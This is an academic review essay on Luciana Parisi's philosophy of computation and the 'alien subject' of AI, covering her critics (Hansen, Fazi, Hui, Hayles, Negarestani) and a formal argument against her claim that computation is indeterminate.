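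The article "Recursive Philosophy and Negative Machines" (Parisi, 2022) applies this criticism to philosophy. It uses Jordan Peele's film *Get Out*, in which white people take over Black people's bodies to extend their own lives. Parisi argues that philosophers have similarly treated the medium of thought as a slave-machine that extends the thinker's powers and contributes nothing of its own. Both philosophy and automation would have to change their basic assumptions to make room for what Parisi calls "machine propositions".

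Two articles from September 2025 are less hopeful about plurality. *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics* (Dixon-Román and Parisi, 2025) argues that a diversity of technologies may not be enough to break with a recursive system that serves war and extraction. It treats noise, the disturbance that a system works to control, as a sign of continuing rebellion by dispossessed people. "Negpoethics" is short for "negative-political-ethics". *Recursive apocalypse* (Dixon-Román, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies recursive colonialism to fascism and the worldwide spread of AI systems, and again proposes cosmo-computation as a form of resistance. The role of the alien has also changed. In 2019 it was a possible mode of machine reasoning, whereas in 2025 Dixon-Román and Parisi describe contingency as carrying "the marks of the negation of the alien".

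Parisi also teaches in this area. Duke University lists a course on media philosophy, "Systems, Information, Capital", for autumn 2025. The *Fall 2026 Program in Literature Course Offerings* adds "AI Ethics and Aesthetics", which treats large language models as "culture machines" that shape meaning and value. These courses introduce students to Parisi's field, but there is no confirmed case of a Duke student building on the alien subject.

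### Parisi against Negarestani

Pedro Farias Mentor, a doctoral student at the University of Brasília, has made one of the fullest uses of the idea outside Parisi's circle. Mentor's *Objeto alien, extração infinita, ou das inteligências artificiais* (2025) compares Parisi with Reza Negarestani, the philosopher who wrote *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). Both philosophers think AI could be more than a tool and that a subject need not be human, but they disagree about what would make a machine a subject.

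Mentor explains that, for Negarestani, intelligence is the ability to take part in giving and asking for reasons. A thermostat responds to cold, but a person who says it is cold takes on a commitment. Others can ask how the person knows, and the person ought to withdraw the statement if the thermometer reads 30°C. A community's shared norms make these demands possible, and its members can revise the norms by giving further reasons. A machine would become a subject by joining such a practice and answering for what it says, whatever was going on inside it. Processing power alone would not be enough, so Negarestani regards a superintelligence without language, norms or social life as a myth.

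Mentor prefers Parisi's view mainly out of concern about who sets the norms. Mentor adopts Elzahra Osman's criticism of Negarestani, which is that a universal standard of reason can repeat the colonial habit of judging every difference by one's own measure. Negarestani can say that reason develops by facing its limits and accepting corrections from other traditions. But Osman replies that these traditions must still make their case in a form that the existing community recognises as reasoning. Mentor thinks Parisi avoids this problem because the incomputable leaves room for kinds of machine thinking that no norm has defined in advance. On this reading, the AI subject is an unstable product of processes that change as they run.

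Mentor finds value in Negarestani's hope that reason could free people at a time when companies build algorithms for profit. Mentor also considers Parisi's theory incomplete, because the incomputable might remain an abstraction with no effect on actual AI systems, and the theory's technical character could make it hard for marginalised communities to use. Mentor therefore ends by calling for work with African, Indigenous and other traditions of technology.

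A further reply can be inferred from Negarestani's position, though Mentor does not discuss it. A damaged memory chip or a random number generator can make a machine produce unexpected results. If some unexpected results are thought and others are only noise, unpredictability can't distinguish them, because noise is unpredictable too. Norms can, because they let us ask whether a new result solves a problem, corrects an error or gives someone a reason to change their mind. The colonial criticism also needs norms, because anyone who calls a hierarchy unjust is offering a reason and expects others to respond to it.

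Parisi's 2019 work offers a better answer to this than Mentor's account of her does. If a learning system forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises a rule, then its departure from the old rule has a direction that random noise lacks. But testing requires a standard of success, so this answer brings norms back in. The remaining disagreement is about where the norms come from. Negarestani thinks they require a community whose members answer to one another, while Parisi's argument depends on them arising, at least partly, within the machine's own activity. The 2025 work on noise doesn't settle this, because noise can disrupt an unjust system without being a thought.

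Negarestani's view also has a drawback. If we recognise thinking only when a machine gives reasons that we can assess, we might miss a kind of thinking that does not resemble ours. Parisi allows for such thinking but has not said how anyone would recognise it.

### Other uses, and language models

The media theorist Mercedes Bunz connected Parisi with the alien before the 2019 article appeared, in the 2017 essay "Technology", which the Creative AI Lab reprinted in Bunz, Khan and colleagues (2020), *Aesthetics of New AI*. Bunz briefly discusses Parisi's use of Omega, reading it as the starting point for "an immanent critique of algorithmic practices", one that works from within computation and doesn't need to appeal to human feeling or creativity. Bunz puts the idea to a somewhat different use, arguing that all technology has an alien logic because nobody can fully predict or control the world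 it will open up, but that people still decide whose interests it serves. A mobile phone lets a boss reach workers at the weekend and lets someone be available to an elderly parent. Bunz describes Omega as one of the computer's "blind spots", whereas Parisi thinks the incomputable is part of how computation works.

P. Taylor Webb (2026) applies Parisi's earlier theory to education in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, a chapter in a University of Minnesota Press book on learning and algorithms. The chapter draws directly on *Contagious Architecture* and the 2011 article. Webb contrasts systems that follow "if-then" rules with the view that learning emerges from a body's interaction with its surroundings. Webb then uses soft thought to propose another option, "alien learning", in which randomness and incompleteness inside computation become a source of new ways to learn. This extends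 Parisi's argument, but Webb never mentions the alien subject. Webb discusses language models only in passing, remarking that Turing's halting problem has had little influence on many of the people who build them. If so, the theory's relevance to these systems must rest on something other than their designers' intentions.

The Bureau had approached language models earlier and more directly. In 2021 it commissioned *Secrets and Machines* (Plaue and Morgan, 2021), which put questions from the Bureau's symposium to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. The Bureau listed the model as a contributor. In e-flux's extract, Plaue and Morgan interpret GPT-3's claims about secrets of the universe. They conclude that a system could have recorded and analysed everything and still understand none of it, so interpretation, a familiar job for the humanities, remains necessary. This conclusion offers little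 support for seeing GPT-3 as an alien subject.

Parisi returned to current AI after news reports that a system had become sentient. In *Negative Aesthetics*, Parisi (2023) asks whether machines could have an aesthetics that doesn't simply repeat what companies have programmed, without trying to settle whether the reports were right. The two hosts of the podcast Disintegrator credit Parisi with a major influence on their artistic practice and recommend "The Alien Subject of AI" to listeners, though they single out Parisi's earlier writing on reproduction as the influence.

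Parisi's vocabulary has reached art and educational research, but the term "alien subject" has stayed mostly within philosophy and media theory. It has no known use in computer science, and even the discussions that connect it to language models have come mainly from Parisi and the Bureau.

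## Do the criticisms of Parisi's account of computation succeed?

Few critics argue with Parisi by name. Lecomte reviewed Parisi's *Contagious Architecture* in the magazine *Mute* in 2013, and Ikoniadou reviewed it in *Computational Culture* in 2014. Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, quotes a line in which Ikoniadou places algorithms in a "middle zone", neither wholly abstract nor wholly actual, but this summarises the theory more than it challenges it. The more serious objections come from people who share Parisi's sources and interests. Most of them criticise another thinker's version of a premise that Parisi also holds.

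### Hansen's inversion of Whitehead

The media theorist Mark Hansen, who chairs the Duke programme in which Parisi teaches, criticises her by name. According to Díaz Alva, Hansen's book *Feed-Forward* (2015) lists Parisi and Portanova with Brian Massumi, Erin Manning and Steven Shaviro as readers who approach Whitehead through Deleuze. Hansen complains that they place everything creative in concrescence, the process in which an event forms. On their reading, he says, a finished event, or superject, is inert until a new event takes it up.

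Hansen reverses the priority, arguing that finished events set off new ones. Concrescence is "sparked into becoming" by the settled world and serves mainly to add more superjects to it. Finished events stay active because of their "real potentiality". *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (Hansen 2024) defines this as what could have happened in the past but didn't, and which remains available to what happens next. A phone's motion sensor, for example, takes readings many times a second without its owner noticing. For Hansen, each reading changes what can happen next even before a program or a person uses it, whereas on the view he rejects, it does nothing creative until then. He calls the whole field of such influences "worldly sensibility", and thinks computers matter partly because they enlarge it.

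If Hansen is right, Parisi looked for novelty in the wrong place, in the moment when a pure possibility such as an incomputable number enters an event. But this criticism fits Parisi only loosely. Massumi, who is on the same list, calls digital processing "machinic habit" and holds that new things arise only in the analogue, which is close to the opposite of Parisi's view. Finished results also have some role in Parisi and Portanova's account of the R&Sie(n) city, where what the robot has built alters the data for what it builds next. Hansen also grants that Whitehead's writings largely justify the reading he rejects, so if Parisi made a mistake, it was in following Whitehead.

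In *Toward a Communicative Cosmos*, a draft conference paper on Whitehead and media, Segall thinks Hansen should not have granted even that. Segall quotes Whitehead's statement that the situation from which a new event starts already "includes a factor of activity". On Segall's reading, finished events were never inert, and Whitehead gave their passage into new events as much weight as concrescence. Hansen also finds Whitehead too human-centred, because he explains causal influence through our awareness of the last fraction of a second. Segall answers that Whitehead used this only as a familiar example and then extended it to events of every size. On this account the inversion is unnecessary.

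Segall doesn't mention Parisi, and the reply defends Whitehead more than it defends her. A reader who treated finished events as inert would still have misread Whitehead. Segall makes the stronger case about what Whitehead wrote, but we can't tell from either reading of Whitehead whether a running program does anything that its rules don't determine.

### Contingency inside or outside the machine

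Díaz Alva takes from Lushetich and colleagues three meanings of contingency in computing: the machine may behave unstably, its results may be unpredictable, or the computation may bring something new into being. Parisi needs the third, which is the strongest. Díaz Alva then asks where the contingency comes from. On the "externality thesis" it comes from the world around the computer, and on the "internality thesis" it comes from computation itself.

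Díaz Alva associates Yuk Hui and Aden Evens with external contingency. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui treats the contingent as the improbable, and argues that machine learning tames it by reducing it to what is most probable. A shop's recommendation system, for example, can learn from an odd purchase. Hui writes that recursive technology "demands constant contingencies". Evens, in a 2023 chapter, points to history and material circumstances, and to "a feedback loop between people and machines". Neither passage is about Parisi, but both are a problem for her theory, because if contingency comes from users, data and accidents, a program running on its own has none.

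Fazi's *Contingent Computation* (2018) gives the fullest defence of internal contingency. It focuses on programs that work exactly as they should, rather than on glitches. Such a program resembles a formal system, which looks closed because it derives results from axioms by fixed rules. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Turing found problems that no step-by-step procedure can solve. Fazi concludes that one can always add more axioms to the system and more steps to the calculation, and that computation therefore involves quantities that "cannot be fully counted". Fazi gives this infinity the role that eternal objects have in Whitehead's philosophy. On this account, the preset rule doesn't "have to be other than itself in order to be contingent".

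Fazi's and Parisi's views were closer at first. Their 2014 chapter relied on Chaitin and said that randomness "works within algorithmic procedures". The passages that Díaz Alva quotes from Fazi's 2018 book rest on Gödel and Turing, and they contain no argument against Parisi. In them, Fazi needs only the claim that formal procedures open onto an infinity they can't exhaust, while Parisi also claims that processing generates a surplus of data. Fazi also wants to "divorce" contingency from anything empirical, so sensors, users and training data play no part in it. Parisi's 2019 work moved toward the empirical, since a system that revises its hypotheses needs evidence.

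In a review of Hansen's *Feed-Forward*, Fazi complained that the book says too little about calculation. Díaz Alva suggests that the two theories complement each other, with Hansen explaining what computational media add to the sensible world and Fazi explaining the operations underneath. Hansen replies to this suggestion in a 2024 article, where he accepts that computation has a character of its own but denies that there is any computation-in-itself.

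The argument starts from Whitehead's claims that actual entities have two poles and that conceptual feelings derive from physical ones. Nothing can take in a pure possibility without also taking in something actual, so a computation exists only as a series of concrete acts, each with its own input, hardware and electricity. For Hansen, contingency results when an act settles something that was open, so a set of axioms cannot be contingent in advance. Hansen asks whether computation as Fazi describes it would have to be contingent "before it actually happens". A purely formal computation is an abstraction from the concrete acts. It is useful for analysis, but mistaking it for the real thing is what Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness.

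Hansen is answering Fazi and doesn't name Parisi, but the argument also applies to Parisi and Portanova, who counted Omega among the eternal objects. They can fairly reply that they never left out the physical side, which for them was the running of hardware and software. That reply isn't quite enough, because in their theory novelty is supposed to come from the mathematics, not the hardware. Since Parisi accepts Whitehead's two poles, Hansen has a good case that incomputable numbers can't produce novelty alone.

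Hansen's own source of novelty is less convincing as an account of what happens inside a program. He takes it from the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, who draws on Turing's late paper about how patterns form in living things. Physical measurement always yields an interval, and fluctuations too small for any instrument to detect can grow until their effects are visible. Hansen concludes that an incomputable remainder of the sensible world stays within computation. This argument works well for the weather. Two atmospheres that match to the last digit a weather station records may differ greatly a week later. But a forecasting program receives only the recorded digits, and if the rest of its starting state is the same, it will produce the same forecast for both. Engineers design digital circuits to ignore small fluctuations by treating one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Longo's fluctuations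 therefore explain why a model's predictions can be wrong, but they don't make the program's own steps any less determined.

### From Omega to a running program

These critics don't test the mathematical step on which Parisi's version depends, so the analysis that follows is this report's own. The closest published remark is by the mathematician Barry Cooper, who wrote that Turing computation creates nothing that was not already in the initial data. In *Actuating Auto(poiesis)*, Zaroukas and Ireland (2015) quote this as a problem for designers who hope computers will extend their creativity. Like Parisi, Zaroukas and Ireland want novelty to come from inside the machine, but they cite her only for a history of cybernetics she wrote with Tiziana Terranova.

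Parisi's starting point, that Omega is incomputable, is sound. But Omega is a sum over every program that the machine can run, and any one program contributes at most one term. A program that adds 2 and 3 gives 5, whatever Omega's millionth digit may be. More generally, write *s*ₜ for the complete state of a machine after *t* steps, including its program and data, and *F* for the rule that produces the next state:

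*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ)

If the machine starts twice from the same *s*₀, then *s*₁ is the same both times, and therefore so is every later state. Turing's and Chaitin's proofs depend on this rather than weaken it, because "does this program halt?" has a single answer only if the program behaves the same way each time.

A program's behaviour can be determined even if nobody can work it out in advance, though unpredictability is easily mistaken for indeterminacy. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Someone who doesn't know whether such a number exists can't say whether the program will stop. Yet each check is a piece of arithmetic with one correct answer, so the uncertainty is about the run as a whole and not about any individual step.

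So Parisi needs a further premise, and the 2015 essay on instrumental reason offers one in its claim that the output outgrows the input. The abstract of Parisi (2015) says that Chaitin "has demonstrated" that incomputability and randomness are the condition of computation. Outputs certainly can be longer than inputs, since one line of code will print a million zeros. But length isn't information in Chaitin's sense, usually written *K*, which counts only the digits of the shortest program for a sequence. If a program *p* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, then a description of *p* and a description of *x* are together enough to reproduce *y*. It follows that

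*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a fixed number of extra digits for combining the two descriptions. By Chaitin's own measure, then, a computation can't add more information than this fixed allowance, however long its output becomes. The mathematics points away from Parisi's conclusion.

The word "randomness" adds to the difficulty. Parisi writes that rules are "always accompanied and infected by randomness", which suggests that randomness affects a program as it runs. Chaitin's term means only that no program much shorter than a sequence can produce it, so Omega's digits can be both random and completely fixed. The coin flips in Omega's definition choose a program but don't affect how it runs.

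A more promising premise is Brouwer's view, which Parisi used in 2019, that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone constructs a proof. Hansen quotes the computer scientist A. A. Cavia, who makes a related argument against Fazi by locating indeterminacy in "the temporal nature of decision procedures" rather than in fixed axioms. On this view, whether the even-number program ever stops may be unsettled as well as unknown, and running it matters. But this helps only with the question of whether the program ever stops. A person can check whether it stops within a thousand steps, and Brouwer didn't object to either-or reasoning about finite cases like this, which include every run that anyone has completed.

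Turing did describe a machine whose computations would directly involve the incomputable. Zaroukas and Ireland discuss this "oracle machine", which can consult an unspecified source for answers that no ordinary program could compute. If the source held Omega's digits, the machine could use them in its calculations. Turing added that the oracle "cannot be a machine", and the software on an architect's computer has no oracle.

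Parisi can still draw on Whitehead to say that an algorithm prehends numbers as potentials, including numbers it can never compute, and that this relation leaves something to be settled in each run. This claim is consistent with Chaitin's theorem but doesn't follow from it. It is also hard to limit to software, because if every actual entity prehends possibilities, the events that make up an abacus are related to Omega too.

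The best defence of Parisi may be to keep her claim that computation produces novelty but drop her claim that it is indeterminate. Turing proved that there is no general method for predicting what programs will do, and for some programs there may be no practical way to learn the result except to run them. The rules of such a program allow only one result, but nobody knows it until the program has run. Parisi was right to attack the idea that the output is already contained in the instructions, which is misleading in these cases. Fazi's description of computation as "a process of determination" also fits this weaker claim.

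An experiment by John Koza and colleagues shows how much the weaker claim can cover. Hayles (2014) explains in *Cognition Everywhere* that their program generated very simple electric circuits, tested how well each one performed, combined the best and repeated the process over hundreds or thousands of generations. Some of the resulting circuits were good enough for a patent or a peer-reviewed journal. If such a program draws on a pseudo-random number generator, someone who reuses the same starting number and settings will get the same circuits, but that would not make them any less new to the engineers who first saw them.

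This defence falls short of Parisi's theory because it establishes unpredictability for some programs, whereas Parisi speaks of computation in general and of novelty in Whitehead's sense. It might not satisfy Zaroukas and Ireland either. They use Peter Cariani's distinction between new combinations of a fixed set of elements and the creation of a new element, which changes what combinations are possible. Koza's program, as Hayles describes it, combines and varies circuits, so it may produce only new combinations.

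### Hayles on thinking and cognition

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist who was also at Duke, cites Parisi in the same article, but the citation isn't critical and doesn't concern soft thought. Hayles supports her own argument with "mnemonic control", Parisi and Steve Goodman's term for the way brands affect people's feelings and memories below the level of awareness. She connects it with the delay of about half a second between perception and consciousness, which faster machines can exploit.

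Hayles's vocabulary does conflict with Parisi's concept of soft thought. Hayles reserves "thinking" for conscious beings and uses "cognition" for a wider range of processes that adapt, respond to tests of fitness and produce results that their parts don't contain. For her, a trading algorithm is cognitive but a hammer isn't, although people design both for a purpose. A glacier isn't cognitive either, because it can't choose a shady valley over a sunny one.

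Part of this disagreement is about words, and Parisi could replace "thought" with "cognition" without losing much. But Parisi and Hayles also disagree about which processes qualify. Prehension extends to stones, so even the most trivial script has soft thought, while Hayles requires a process to adapt. Hayles can therefore describe medical diagnostic systems and ship navigation systems as interpreting ambiguous information without appealing to Omega. Hayles doesn't use this against Parisi, but it seriously challenges the theory. If adaptation and feedback are enough to explain how machines interpret things, Parisi needs some other reason to bring in the incomputable.

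Hayles's account also has an awkward premise, that cognitive systems must show an "intention toward" something. Hayles finds such an intention even in a termite mound, where it is directed at protecting the colony. A sceptic may find this as hard to accept as the claim that a stone prehends water.

### Political vagueness

Objections to Parisi's obscurity and politics have mostly been passing remarks by sympathetic readers. Meyer, for example, found it hard to tell her claims about computers from her claims about the universe, and Mentor feared that the incomputable might remain an abstraction. Díaz Alva considers a similar worry about the whole family of theories, that ontology may seem remote from the systems that now predict and govern people's behaviour. Díaz Alva replies that picturing computers as wholly deterministic encourages people, including critics, to assume that computers exist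 to eliminate contingency.

That is a reason to care which picture is right, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular system. If all algorithms are contingent, a credit-scoring model is contingent whoever owns it and whatever it does to applicants. Hansen's politics are more specific. Companies already collect data about what people's bodies do before those people are aware of it, and he wants people to get that data in time to act on it.

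Hui's account raises a harder problem, because contingency poses little threat to a system that learns from surprises. Parisi comes closest to replying in her 2020 article with Dixon-Román, where they accept this point about recursive systems. Having accepted it, they can't hold that contingency is what makes a system liberating, and the cosmo-computation they propose instead doesn't depend on Omega.
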